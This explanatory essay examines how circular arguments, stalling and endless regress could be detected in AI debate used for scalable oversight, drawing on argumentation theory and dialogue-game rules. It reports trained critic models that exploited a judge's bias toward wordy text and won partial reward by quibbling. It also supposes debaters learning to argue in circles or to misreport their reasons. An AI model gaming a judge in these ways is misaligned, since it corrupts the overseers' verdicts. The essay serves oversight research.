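# Detecting circular, stalling and endless debates between AI systems

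## What counts as a circular, stalling or endless debate?

AI debate is a way of supervising AI systems on work that their supervisors cannot easily check. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and the verdict sets each system's reward in training. The judge can be a person or an AI model weaker than the debaters. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a zero-sum game in which both systems see the question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, before the judge decides.

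The proposal depends on the conjecture that, in such a game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a debater does best by being honest, and a judge who could never have found the answer alone can still pick the right side, because a liar faces an equally capable opponent with an incentive to expose the lie. Irving and colleagues give the example of two debaters recommending a holiday, one in Alaska and the other in Bali. Bali is ahead because it sounds warmer, until Alaska's advocate points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bali's advocate replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement gives the judge new information that could reverse the verdict.

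Scalable oversight means supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still counts debate among the main approaches to it. Experimental results are mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single advocate did not improve it. When weaker AI models judged, debate helped in some settings and hurt in others. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge on coding and logic problems, and debate beat one-sided advocacy in three.

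Training adds a complication because a system in training learns whatever wins. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems by having it play both a solver and a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge stayed reliable for much longer than it did in training without a critic. In early runs without a word limit, however, the critic's replies grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased toward wordy text. Kenton and colleagues also told some critics to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws, but after training those critics behaved just like critics told to attack.

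Telling debaters to avoid circular arguments and delaying tactics would probably not be enough, because training will produce more of these moves if they help debaters win.

### Support, attack and two kinds of ring

Whether a debate is circular depends on how its statements relate to one another. A statement *supports* another when a debater offers it as a reason to accept the other, and *attacks* another when accepting it would be a reason to reject the other. Logicians draw both relations as graphs, with a point for each statement and an arrow for each relation. When arrows form a ring, it matters which kind they are, as two small invented examples show.

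In the patch example, two AI systems debate whether a software patch is safe to install. The debater in favour argues that the patch is safe because its tests are adequate. When the opponent asks why the tests are adequate, the debater answers that the model that wrote them is reliable. When the opponent asks why the model is reliable, the debater answers that the patch is safe. The graph has three points, Patch, Tests and Model, with support arrows from Tests to Patch, from Model to Tests, and from Patch to Model. Following the arrows from any point leads back to it after three steps, and no arrow enters the ring from outside.

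Circular support is a chain of reasons in which a claim ends up supporting itself. For example, a debater might argue that a patch is safe because its tests are adequate, that the tests are adequate because their author is reliable, and that the author is reliable because the patch is safe. Each step looks reasonable, so a judge who checks one at a time may approve all three without noticing that nothing else supports them, and may reach the wrong verdict. If that happens often enough, training teaches debaters to argue in circles, especially long ones that span many turns. The patch may still be safe, but the circular argument is not evidence either way.

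*Cyclic Supports in Recursive Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2024) defines a support cycle as a path of support arrows that leads from an argument back to itself. In the main version of the paper's system, a support arrow marks a necessary condition, so Patch can be accepted only if Tests is accepted. Every argument on a support cycle is defeated, as is every argument that depends on such an argument, whatever else a reasoner accepts. The justification comes from logic programming, where the example would be written as the rules "Patch if Tests", "Tests if Model" and "Model if Patch". Accepting all three claims satisfies these rules, but so does accepting none of them. The convention is to accept only what the rules force, so all three claims are rejected.

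This rule is severe. Because each arrow marks something indispensable, an independent audit of the tests would not be enough to support them if they also needed the model to be reliable. In everyday argument, people often give several reasons for a claim, any one of which would be enough, so an audit would solve the problem. Logicians have not agreed on how to treat support cycles. *Extension-based Semantics of Abstract Dialectical Frameworks* (2014) describes them as the most controversial issue in graphs that have both kinds of arrow. Some systems discard the cycles and others place no restriction on them. Alfano and colleagues note one argument for allowing them, which is that the graph may record what several parties have said. A debate transcript is such a record, and a cycle in it could contain statements from both sides.

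The two-logs example has a different structure, an attack loop, in which arguments attack one another in a closed ring. Two AI systems debate when an intruder entered a computer network. One relies on log A, which contains evidence that log B is corrupt. The other relies on log B, which contains evidence that log A is corrupt. The graph has two points, with an attack arrow from each to the other. Neither point supports itself, and either log would be decent evidence if the other did not exist. The judge may be unable to decide, or may decide on something irrelevant, such as which debater spoke last or sounded surer. If judges tend to favour the last speaker, training will reward whichever debater keeps repeating the attack until the debate's time limit.

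*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) introduced attack graphs, which it calls argumentation frameworks. A standard example in the paper has the same shape as the two logs: Nixon was a pacifist, since he was a Quaker, and Nixon was not a pacifist, since he was a Republican. The paper also shows how such a loop can break. Two speakers from countries at war each blame the other's government for blocking negotiations, because it refuses to recognise their own. Each charge applies equally to the government of the speaker making it. Then one of them adds that the other's government is a terrorist government, which would justify his own side's refusal. The new argument attacks only the opponent's charge, and if the opponent doesn't reply, the speaker who made it wins. In the two-logs example, a maintenance record showing that the disk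 holding log B had failed could break the loop in the same way. A judge facing an attack loop can therefore look for an argument from outside it.

### Debates that go on without going round

An endless regress is a chain of reasons that never repeats and never reaches a stopping point. Suppose the patch's defender had said that the tests are adequate because a second set of tests checked them, that the second set is adequate because a third checked it, and so on. Each answer is new, but each raises the same question again. *The Regress Problem* finds the distinction between regress and circularity in the ancient writer Sextus Empiricus, who set out infinite regress, bare hypothesis (stopping at something merely assumed) and circularity (returning to an earlier reason) as separate modes of sceptical argument.

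Philosophers disagree about whether anything is wrong with an endless chain that never repeats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* compares such a chain to borrowing sugar. Anne borrows a bag from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi. If the chain ends, Anne's sugar came from somebody who is now a bag short. If it never ends, Anne has a bag of sugar that nobody has lost. Many philosophers think that justification, likewise, cannot come from a chain in which everyone merely passes it on. But Ricki Bliss, whose argument the encyclopedia reports, holds that each member of an endless series can have a perfectly good explanation in the next, and that only the existence of the series as a whole goes unexplained. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology*, infinitists exclude any chain in which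 a claim reappears among its own reasons, but hold that no reason is sufficiently justified without a further one. An infinitist would therefore reject the patch ring but might tolerate the unending series of tests, which is a good reason for a judge not to treat the two as the same fault.

No actual debate contains an infinite chain of reasons. Carro and colleagues gave each debater three turns of at most 100 words, and Kenton and colleagues stopped after the critique or after one rebuttal. In practice, an endless debate is one that reaches its limit with the disputed point no closer to being settled. At the cut-off, the judge has seen a series of new reasons and cannot tell from the transcript whether the next would have stood on its own or needed yet another to support it. The judge may then give credit for support that was never provided, and a system in training would learn that always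 having one more reason ready is rewarded.

Repetition in new words is easy to mistake for circular support. Lai (2026), in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, observes that a later turn can return to the same claim without reusing any of the earlier wording. But a debater who says in three different ways that the tests are adequate has only repeated the claim, not used it as a reason for itself. This mostly takes up the judge's attention, though an inattentive judge may also count the three phrasings as three reasons and so reward the repetition.

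Repeating a point can also be legitimate, for instance when the opponent has ignored it. Lai measures repetition with a score called prior-argument similarity, which compares each new claim with the most similar earlier claim in the same debate. A high score means the two claims are close in meaning, but the later one could be a mere restatement, a rebuttal that has to mention its target, or a more careful version of the original.

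Stalling is harder to identify because its definition includes a purpose. A debater stalls by making moves that cannot change the outcome, in order to use up turns or attention. The patch's defender, pressed on whether the model is reliable, might call the word "reliable" ambiguous, ask the opponent to define it, and then raise a new question about the testing budget. The judge loses time and may lose track of the unanswered question. But any of these moves could be fair in some debate. "Reliable" may need a definition, and an honest debater would ask for one in the same words. Whether stalling helps a debater depends on who benefits when time runs out, so a debate protocol (the rules on who may speak, when the debate ends and how it is scored) can encourage it by accident.

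Small rewards may be enough to sustain such habits. The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained began quibbling about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. This seldom won a majority of the judge's votes, but it occasionally won a few, which earned a fraction of the reward. It was not stalling in the full sense, because each critic wrote only one critique and had no turns to waste, but a longer debate would give critics more opportunities to quibble.

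A debate can also be long without any of these faults. Irving and colleagues argue that long arguments are usually long because they branch into many sub-arguments, and that two strong debaters can follow one branch to the point that decides the matter. This favors short debates, and Elasky and colleagues supply some evidence for them. When they removed the rebuttal rounds, the judges did no measurably worse, since almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. But when Kenton and colleagues deliberately weakened their judge, an extra round of rebuttal kept its verdicts more reliable during training. The useful length of a debate seems to depend on the judge, and a long transcript is weak evidence of misbehavior. Length limits can also make it harder for honest debaters to explain subtle errors, which is much of their job. The word limit that stopped the critics from winning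 by sheer volume also left them less room to do this.

Using a judge or a training reward to penalise circling and stalling raises two questions. The first is whether a judge or a piece of software can recognise the fault in a transcript, since a circle may stretch over many turns and change its wording. The second is which debater to penalise. That seems easy in the patch example, where one debater built the whole circle. It seems harder in the two-logs example, because each debater supplied one step of the circle and one of them may be right about the intruder.

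## When is a circular argument a bad argument?

In the patch example, a debater defended the claim that a patch is safe by citing its tests, then the tests' author, and finally the claim itself. Almost anyone would call this a bad argument, but logicians have had trouble explaining why. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, so "the patch is safe, therefore the patch is safe" is valid, and its fault must lie somewhere other than in the deduction. If the patch is safe, the argument is also sound, meaning that it is valid and has true premises.

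A bad circular argument is traditionally said to beg the question, which means that it relies on the point it was supposed to establish. Philosophers disagree about how begging the question relates to circularity. Sgaravatti (2025), in *Begging the Question*, uses "question-begging" and "viciously circular" interchangeably. Betz, in *Petitio principii and circular argumentation*, holds that the two are distinct and that neither is always a defect, so each case needs its own assessment. If Betz is right, finding a circle in a transcript is not enough reason for software to penalise it.

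### Is the conclusion hidden among the premises?

De Morgan's thesis, named after the nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan, holds that the conclusion of a question-begging argument is always identical to one of its premises or to part of one. Aristotle similarly insisted that every question-begging refutation contains a premise that is "the same" as the conclusion, although *Begging the Question as a Criticism of an Argument in Itself* (2016) describes his examples as a mixed lot. The thesis fits simple cases, such as a textbook example from the CAUL OER Collective: the sky is blue and the grass is green, therefore the sky is blue. It also fits arguments whose conclusions restate a premise in different words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from the logician Richard Whately, in which someone argues that unlimited free speech benefits the state because it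 serves the community for everyone to express their opinions without limit.

Deciding when two statements are "the same" is difficult, however. *Inference, Circularity, and Begging the Question* (McKeon, 2015) quotes a warning from the philosophers John Woods and Douglas Walton that strict identity covers only the obvious cases, while logical equivalence covers far too many. To see why equivalence is too broad, suppose that premise P guarantees conclusion C. Then P is equivalent to "P and C", because adding C adds nothing that P doesn't already guarantee, and "P and C" contains the conclusion. So if a critic may replace a premise with an equivalent one, every valid argument begs the question.

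Some arguments also beg the question without asserting their conclusion in any premise. McKeon discusses a story by the philosopher David Sanford in which a man walks from the library to his department's office, goes into the back room and finds Jones there. When a colleague asks where Jones is, the man replies that Jones is either at the library or in the back room, that he has just come from the library and Jones wasn't there, and that Jones must therefore be in the back room. This is a disjunctive syllogism (P or Q, not P, therefore Q). Neither premise asserts Q, since someone who says "P or Q" has not said which is true. But the man believes the "or" claim only because he has just seen Jones in the back room. Sanford calls the argument a sham because the man is not giving his real reason.

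Similarly, a debater could argue that an intruder entered a network on Monday or Tuesday, that it wasn't Monday, and that it was therefore Tuesday. If the only reason for leaving out Wednesday is that the debater already believes it was Tuesday, the argument proves nothing, even though no statement in the transcript repeats another.

De Morgan's thesis is also not a safe test in the other direction. The philosopher Roy Sorensen gives this example: "Some arguments appear in black ink. Therefore, some arguments appear in black ink." The premise and conclusion are identical, but a doubter who sees the argument printed in black ink has a good reason to accept the conclusion, because the argument is itself an example.

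### What the audience would have to know first

On the epistemic account, an argument begs the question if someone would have to know the conclusion to know one of the premises. This explains what is wrong with the man's answer about Jones. Walton (2006), in *Epistemic and Dialectical Models of Begging the Question*, traces the idea to Aristotle's *Prior Analytics*, in which a proof must start from premises that are better known than its conclusion. Sgaravatti's *Petitio Principii* gives a more exact version. An argument is circular relative to a body of evidence if and only if someone with that evidence would need a justified belief in the conclusion to have justified beliefs in the premises. A justified belief here is one that the person actually holds on good grounds, so merely having those grounds available is not enough.

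Making circularity relative to evidence helps with an old worry about deduction. John Stuart Mill argued that every syllogism begs the question if one treats it as a proof of its conclusion. For example, all humans are mortal and Socrates is human, so Socrates is mortal. Mill thought nobody could be sure that all humans are mortal without already being sure that Socrates is. If he was right, ordinary deductions beg the question, and it is useless to criticize an argument for doing so.

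In another of Sanford's examples, all the members of a club attended the University of Texas and Twardowski is a member, so Twardowski attended the University of Texas. Someone who established the general claim by asking every member, including Twardowski, learns nothing from this argument, but someone who read a bylaw restricting membership to people who attended the university does learn something. The argument is equally valid for both people, so its validity cannot be what makes it question-begging.

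Sanford's own version is harder because the bylaw exists, but the speaker has never heard of it and has instead asked all the members. Sanford says the argument begs the question because this speaker's belief in the premise depends on the conclusion. John Biro disagrees because the bylaw makes it possible to know the premise without relying on the conclusion. McKeon says it depends on the argument's purpose. The argument may show that good reasons exist, whoever has them, and still fail to persuade a particular person through reasons that person accepts. An AI debate has to persuade a judge, and a judge who has never seen the bylaw can't rely on it if neither debater mentions it.

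Ebert's *Question-Begging Arguments as Ones That Do Not Extend Knowledge* proposes a criterion meant to avoid this dependence on particular people. On this criterion, a valid argument begs the question if and only if it could not help an idealised reasoner, the "Never-failing Minimally Competent Knower", learn anything new. This gives the same answer whoever reads the argument, but an argument that could help some possible reasoner may still be useless to the judge actually reading it.

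### What the debater undertook to prove

On the dialectical account, a party begs the question by asking the other side to grant what it has the burden of proving. In one of Walton's examples, Helen has undertaken to show Bob that tipping is a bad practice. She argues that it makes recipients feel undignified. Bob asks why they feel undignified, and she answers that tipping is a bad practice. Helen has used her thesis as a premise while it was still in dispute, and an observer can see this without knowing what either of them believes.

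To judge a circular argument, a reader has to know what it was meant to prove. *Que révèle l'activité de validation de démonstration circulaire sur la compréhension* (2026), a French study of circular proofs in geometry, examines a proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, which uses that equality as a premise. The argument is a valid proof that *if* a triangle is isosceles and has equal base angles, then its base angles are equal. It fails only as a proof of the intended theorem, so a reader who doesn't know which theorem was intended has no grounds for rejecting it.

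Whether a circle is a fault also depends on whether it is offered as proof or as explanation. Walton imagines an economist who says that a state is in recession because people are leaving, that they are leaving because taxes are too high, and that taxes are high because the recession has put people out of work. This would be worthless as proof of a recession but could be useful as an explanation, because recessions can reinforce themselves. Circles are common in science too. Walton mentions the complaint that geologists date fossils by the rocks around them and rocks by the fossils inside them, but he does not consider this circle vicious. Norton argues in *Circularity* that circles are inevitable in any large enough set of relations of inductive support, even though debaters treat the exposure of one as certain defeat. A judge who treated circles the same way would undervalue a good deal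 of sound evidence.

Walton thinks that the epistemic and dialectical accounts can work together. Both concern whether an argument performs its "probative function" of removing a listener's doubt, using premises that the listener can accept independently of the conclusion. But he finds the dialectical account easier to apply, because a party's commitments are recorded while beliefs are private. Charles Hamblin's formal dialogue games, published in 1970, keep a record of each party's commitments.

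In Walton's dialogues, the person who asks the questions is also the person to convince. In an AI debate, the opponent asks the questions, but the debater has to convince the judge. The opponent has an incentive to grant nothing, while the judge may already accept much of what the opponent disputes. Debate designers who adopt the dialectical account therefore have to decide whose agreement counts.

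### Robinson's doubt

Richard Robinson argued in 1971 that begging the question is not a fallacy. *Breaking out of the Circle* (Caravello, 2018) reports that he recognised only two proper ways to condemn an argument. One can say that the conclusion doesn't follow or that one doesn't accept the premises. An accusation of begging the question does neither, so Robinson regarded the ban on begging the question as a rule of an old-fashioned competitive game, meaning the debating contests that Aristotle wrote about.

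Sorensen replied with the argument "Begging the question is a fallacy, therefore begging the question is a fallacy." Robinson concedes the point if he accepts this argument, and also if he rejects it as question-begging. But he can still say the premise is false, which is one of his two permitted complaints. Caravello thinks Sorensen should have tried to persuade Robinson from premises he might accept.

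Caravello offers another argument for that purpose. Its first premise is Robinson's own view, that a deduction deserves condemnation if and only if it is invalid or has a false premise. Its second premise is that this very deduction deserves condemnation. It concludes that this deduction is invalid or has a false premise. If Robinson accepts both premises, he has to call the deduction invalid, although its form is plainly valid. If he rejects the second premise, then the deduction does not deserve condemnation, so by his own standard all its premises are true, including the one he has just rejected. But the argument works by self-reference, much like the sentence "this sentence is false", as Caravello acknowledges. Such sentences cause trouble for almost every theory of truth, so the argument is weak evidence against Robinson in particular.

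A judge can do a lot with Robinson's two complaints. Faced with the patch argument, the judge can refuse to accept that the tests' author is reliable. It is harder to notice that the disputed claim itself was the reason given for thinking the author reliable. An AI debate is a competitive game, so its designers can ban begging the question, whether or not the ban is a rule of logic.

### Finding the circle in the chain of reasons

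McKeon tries to define the fault in terms of the propositions an argument depends on. A direct premise is one that the argument offers for its conclusion. An indirect premise is one that the audience accepts, or would have to accept, as support for another premise in order to accept the conclusion. If the direct and indirect premises together include the conclusion, they are *propositionally circular*, and the argument begs the question for that audience.

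On McKeon's view, this is a defect because inferring a claim means believing it as a result of believing something else. No belief can cause itself, so anyone who argues this way invites the audience to make an inference that nobody can make. The definition covers the disjunctive syllogism about Jones, since "Jones is in the back room" is the speaker's indirect premise for the "or" claim. McKeon describes the idea as syntactic, but a reader cannot find every indirect premise in the text, because some exist only in the audience's reasons for accepting what the arguer left unsupported. Kent Wilson objected that these reasons are often hard to discover. McKeon replies that people can often learn them from background knowledge and from what others reveal as they argue.

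*Going Around in Circles* (2024) uses a formal system to distinguish two types of circular argument by examining the steps between propositions. An argument is viciously circular when it relies on an inference step that directly or indirectly supports itself. In the other type, one of the premises is the same proposition as the conclusion, which is harmless on its own. Every argument with a self-supporting step also has its conclusion among its premises, but the reverse is not true.

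The original patch argument is vicious by this criterion because its last step, from "the tests are adequate" to "the patch is safe", supports itself. The adequacy of the tests rests on the reliability of their author, which rests on the safety of the patch, which rests on that same step.

Suppose that an independent audit has found the patch safe. The debater argues that the audit shows the patch is safe, that the patch's safety shows the tests' author is reliable, that the author's reliability shows the tests are adequate, and that the tests' adequacy shows the patch is safe. The conclusion again appears among the premises, but the audit supports it independently, so no step supports itself and the circle is harmless. Walton makes a similar point about references. If Smith asks a bank for credit, names Jones as a referee and then vouches for Jones, the bank has learned nothing. If a third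 person also vouches for Jones, there is still a circle but apparently no fallacy.

A harmless circle can still mislead a judge about how much evidence there is. *Two forms of minimality in ASPIC+* (2017) gives examples of circular arguments in ASPIC+, a formal system for building arguments from premises and rules, that keep the same conclusions when their loops are removed. If we remove the loop from the audited argument, the audit remains as the only reason to believe the patch is safe. The detour through the tests and their author adds no evidence, so a judge who counts it as a second reason counts the audit twice. Removing the loop from the original argument leaves only an unsupported claim that the patch is safe.

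The 2024 criterion also allows simple repetition. In "the patch is safe, therefore the patch is safe", the premise is an assumption and does not depend on the step that follows it. The argument is therefore harmless in the formal sense, but it gives a judge who doubts the patch no reason to accept it. A debate protocol that penalised only self-supporting steps would accept this answer and penalise the more elaborate one.

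### What a transcript can settle

The accounts agree about the original patch argument more than their definitions might suggest. They disagree when the judge already has good evidence from outside the debate that the tests' author is reliable.

| Account | Judge has no other evidence | Judge already has evidence that the author is reliable | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Morgan's thesis | Begs the question if the three steps count as one argument, though no single step does | Same verdict | The transcript, and a way to tell when two sentences mean the same |
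| Epistemic account | Begs the question | Does not | The judge's evidence |
| Dialectical account, with the opponent's agreement counting | Begs the question | Begs the question | The transcript, and a record of who must prove what |
| Propositional circularity | Begs the question | Does not | The judge's reasons for accepting each premise |
| Self-supporting steps | Vicious | Vicious | The transcript, with every step identified |

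De Morgan's thesis, the dialectical account and the test for self-supporting steps can all be applied to a transcript, provided that someone has recorded what each debater set out to prove. If the judge has independent evidence about the author, the judge's confidence comes from that evidence and not from the debater's last answer, so it is reasonable to call the argument circular, though this may seem harsh on the debater. The debater could avoid circularity by citing the author's record, which would give the opponent something to examine.

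More seriously, transcript checks miss arguments like the one about Monday and Tuesday. Whether that argument begs the question depends on why the judge accepts that there were only two possible days, and the transcript may not include the reason. The epistemic account and propositional circularity both cover this case, but a checker can apply them only if it knows what the judge already believes and why.

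Some of this may be testable with an AI judge. One could ask the judge whether the intruder must have come on one of those two days, then ask a fresh copy the same question, telling it to treat Tuesday as unproven. If only the first copy agrees, its agreement probably depended on the conclusion. This test would be harder with people, who cannot forget the case between questions.

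## Can the rules of a dialogue forbid circular answers?

A program that can't access a judge's beliefs can still use the kind of record kept in Hamblin's dialogue games. A dialogue game is a formal set of rules for the moves and replies of two arguing parties. Each party has a commitment store, a public list of the statements it is currently bound by.

Caminada gives a short example in *On the formalization Socratic dialogue*. A speaker claims that there will be tax relief next year, and the claim is added to the speaker's store, a list of commitments. The listener asks why, which adds no commitments. The speaker answers that politicians have promised it, and this answer is also added to the speaker's store. When the listener concedes the original claim, it is added to the listener's store. If rules about these stores could forbid circular answers, a program could enforce them by comparing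 each answer with the two stores.

### Hamblin's Why-Because game

*Arresting Circles in Formal Dialogues* (Woods and Walton, 1978) restates a game that Hamblin designed for studying fallacies. Two players, White and Black, take turns, and White goes first. They have five kinds of move.

| Move | Purpose | Effect on the stores |
|---|---|---|
| Statement S | Asserts S | S enters the speaker's store. It also enters the hearer's store unless the hearer denies it, disowns it or asks why. |
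| No commitment S | Withdraws S | S leaves the speaker's store, unless it is an axiom. |
| Question S, T? | Asks which of S and T is true | "S or T" enters both stores, unless the hearer rejects it. |
| Why S? | Asks for a reason | S enters the hearer's store, unless the hearer denies or disowns it. |
| Resolve S | Tells the hearer to stop holding both S and not-S | The hearer must withdraw one of them. |

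A player asked "Why S?" can deny S, withdraw it, restate it using a definition, or give a reason. Giving a reason means asserting two statements, T and "if T then S". The second states the link between the reason and the claim, so the other player can question that link separately.

The stores hold only what the players have put there, so a player can accept A and "if A then B" without being committed to B. Hamblin considered requiring each store to be consistent but decided against it, because players would have to detect even very remote consequences of what they had said.

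These basic rules allow circular answers. White asks why the patch is safe, and Black answers that the tests are adequate. When White then asks why the tests are adequate, Black answers that the patch is safe. Woods and Walton call this kind of exchange a circle game. Black can add any number of intermediate reasons before returning to the claim that the patch is safe.

### Two rules against circles

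Two further rules are meant to prevent this. Rule (W) lets a player ask "Why S?" only if the hearer is committed to S and the speaker is not, because asking for a reason to believe something one already accepts would be academic. Rule (R1) requires the answer to deny S, withdraw S, or use only statements that both players already accept.

Suppose White asks "Why A?", which (W) allows because Black accepts A and White doesn't. Black replies with B and "if B then A". (R1) allows this reply only if White already accepts both statements. But if White accepts B, (W) forbids White to ask "Why B?" on the next turn, so Black never gets to answer that question with A.

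Preventing circular answers requires both rules. Walton points out that if only answers were restricted, White could question B despite having accepted it, and Black could then reply with A. If only questions were restricted, Black could offer B before White had accepted it, White could ask why, and Black could again return to A.

Together the rules stop the circle at its first step, but they ban much more than the problem requires, because they also stop honest chains of reasoning there. Suppose Black wants to defend the patch by citing an independent audit that White has never heard of. (R1) forbids this answer because White isn't yet committed to the audit's findings. Black can assert the findings in a separate move, but an opponent in an AI debate would probably refuse to accept them, which would leave an honest debater with almost nothing to say. The ban on answering with something new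 also blocks endless regress.

### A circle that breaks no rule

Woods and Walton found that the rules still allow some circular arguments. Their four-step counterexample uses letters for the claims. In the patch example, A can stand for "the patch is safe" and B for "the tests are adequate". Both players accept that each claim implies the other. At the start, Black accepts both claims and White accepts only B.

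| Step | What happens | Why the rules allow it | What White then accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White asks why the patch is safe. Black cites the tests. | Black accepts A and White does not. Both accept B and the link from B to A. | B |
| 2 | White agrees that the patch is safe. Black moves on to another subject. | Either player may make a statement. | A and B |
| 3 | White has second thoughts, withdraws B and asks why the tests are adequate. Black cites the safety of the patch. | Black accepts B and White no longer does. Both accept A and the link from A to B. | A |
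| 4 | White agrees that the tests are adequate. | Either player may make a statement. | A and B |

White seems to have accepted A because of B, and then B because of A. White is also briefly inconsistent at step 3, where it still accepts that the patch is safe and that its safety implies adequate tests, but refuses to accept that the tests are adequate. The game allows this because its rules don't require players to accept the consequences of their commitments.

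Woods and Walton explain what has gone wrong by comparing Hamblin's game with a model by the logician Saul Kripke. The points in Kripke's model represent stages of an inquiry, and a statement verified at one stage stays verified at every later stage. This makes circularity easy to define, since a good argument has to lead to a conclusion that was not yet established when its premises were. If the stages form a single line, allowing only new statements as conclusions at each stage is enough to ban every circle. White accepted B from the beginning and A later, so this rule would allow the argument from B to A but not the argument from A back to B.

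Woods and Walton call a system *cumulative* if accepted statements stay accepted. Kripke's model is cumulative, but Hamblin's game isn't, because it lets White drop B. After White drops B, it is much less clear that Black's last answer goes backwards, because White has asked for a reason and received one that uses only statements White still accepts. Woods and Walton concede that one could accuse White of vacillating and clear Black of begging the question. They conclude that whether commitments accumulate matters more than whether a theory is about knowledge or about dialogue, which is what philosophical accounts of begging the question divide over.

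A designer can avoid the problem by forbidding withdrawal. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025) describes a game in which software agents share observations, verdicts, advice and concerns. The game uses Hamblin's commitment stores, but its update rule only adds to them. This is reasonable for agents pooling what they know, but in a debate it would hold debaters to every mistake, including those an honest debater would want to correct.

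### Recording who accepted what, and why

Woods and Walton also considered tracking reasons. They define A as *grounded* on B if one player asserts A immediately after the other offers both B and "if B then A". A dialogue is circular if two statements are grounded on each other. This definition correctly flags the four-step dialogue, because White asserts A right after Black offers B, and later asserts B right after Black offers A.

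They were not satisfied with this definition. When White withdraws B, it is unclear whether White's acceptance of A is still grounded on B. White may have found another reason for A since then, or may have had one all along. The definition also depends on timing. If White waited a turn before agreeing that the patch is safe, the definition would not link the two statements, even though White's reasoning might be the same.

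A stricter version would require players to name their reasons when they accept a claim, and to give up the claim if they withdraw its only reason. In the four-step dialogue, White would then have to give up A after withdrawing B, and (R1) would prevent Black from using A in the next answer. If White had named the independent audit as a second reason for A, White would keep A and Black could use it, which seems right because the audit would support both claims. The rule gives sensible results in both cases, but it depends on players reporting their reasons truthfully, and a debater in training would learn to report whichever reasons helped it win.

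Walton later argued that the four-step dialogue contains a circle but no fallacy. When White withdraws B, Black's first argument no longer counts, so Black may argue for B from something White still accepts. This is fair to Black, who has used only what White granted, but it is less reassuring for anyone deciding whether to install the patch. Without Black's first argument, White has no argument that the patch is safe, yet still accepts that claim and uses it to conclude that the tests are adequate.

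### Mackenzie's record of challenges

*Question-begging in non-cumulative systems* (Mackenzie, 1979) replies to Woods and Walton with a game called DC, which lets players withdraw commitments. *Computational Uses of Philosophical Dialogue Theories* (Moore and Hobbes, 1996) describes a slightly amended version. Each player has a store of commitments that starts empty, and a statement by either player enters both stores. Unlike Hamblin's game, DC also records challenges. When White asks "Why A?", A leaves White's store and the challenge enters it. Black may not answer a challenge with a statement that White is challenging.

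This stops the simple circle in a different place. White challenges A, and Black answers with B. When White challenges B, Black can't return to A, because White's challenge to A is still on record. Black can answer with something new, though, such as the audit, even if White has never accepted it. DC therefore allows a chain of reasons and forbids only a return to a challenged claim, which makes it a better fit for debate than (W) and (R1). But DC doesn't stop an endless regress, since every new reason is a legal answer.

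In DC, players can withdraw commitments, but challenges accumulate. White challenged A at step 1 of the four-step dialogue, so DC also blocks Black's last answer there. Black can instead demand that White resolve the inconsistency in White's position. Caminada explains that a player can make this demand when the other asks "Why q?" while committed to both p and "if p then q". White would then have to accept that the tests are adequate or give up one of the commitments that imply it.

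Because challenges are permanent, a defender can't use a challenged claim to support anything else, even after giving a good answer to the challenge. Woods and Walton objected in 1982 that DC therefore bans some legitimate arguments. Moore and Hobbes suggest that the best technical solution may be to let a player reuse a challenged statement once the challenger has asserted it, though they left this out of their first prototype to avoid complexity. This change would allow more legitimate arguments, but it would also allow the circular one in the four-step dialogue. DC would no longer forbid Black's last answer, because White asserts at step 2 that the patch is safe.

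### What happened when computers played the game

*Computational Agents as a Test-Bed to Study the Philosophical Dialogue Model "DE"* (Yuan, Moore and Grierson, 2003) tested DC by having two computer programs, Simon and Chris, debate capital punishment. Each program had a fixed set of statements and chose at random among the replies its simple strategies produced. A third program rejected illegal moves. Random play produces strange debates, but it can expose faults in the rules that sensible players would never run into.

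In four transcripts, the programs made 258 legal moves, and the researchers considered 19 of them fallacious. The referee intervened 35 times, and the researchers considered 24 of these interventions inappropriate. These figures cover several kinds of fault and depend on the researchers' own judgments, but a referee that is wrong in about two-thirds of its interventions would be a poor basis for penalties.

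Some of the errors came from DC's treatment of begging the question. In one debate, Simon asked why innocent people get killed, Chris gave a reason, and Simon raised no objection. When Chris later used the claim that innocent people get killed to answer another challenge, the referee rejected the answer as begging the question because Simon's challenge to that claim was still on record. In another debate, Simon asked why truth is always on the side of most people, and Chris answered that capital punishment is not acceptable. This was the thesis Chris was supposed to defend, but the referee allowed the answer because Simon had never formally challenged the thesis.

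Mackenzie had by then relaxed the rule. In his later version, an answer is acceptable if it is not under challenge, or if it follows in one step from the challenger's own commitments. Chris's answer in the debate about innocent people would have been acceptable under this version, because Simon had let both the reason and its link to the claim stand. But the rule would also have allowed Chris to use the disputed thesis as a reason.

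Other faults came from how DC handles commitments. Since each statement enters both stores, Chris became committed to "capital punishment is acceptable" merely because Simon had said it. When Chris then said the opposite, Simon demanded that Chris resolve the contradiction. The programs also challenged their own statements, which no rule prevented.

A ban on repeating anything in both stores also caused trouble. Simon asked Chris whether capital punishment was acceptable, and the referee rejected both "yes" and "no" because both statements were already in both stores, so Chris could only withdraw. Wells and Snaith (2022), in *Reconsidering RepStat Rules in Dialectical Games*, argue that such bans help to guarantee that dialogues between software agents end, but fit human conversation badly. They mention a 1997 BBC interview in which Jeremy Paxman asked the politician Michael Howard the same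 question at least twelve times because the answers were unsatisfactory. Under a strict ban on repetition, Howard would have won by evading the question.

### A revised game

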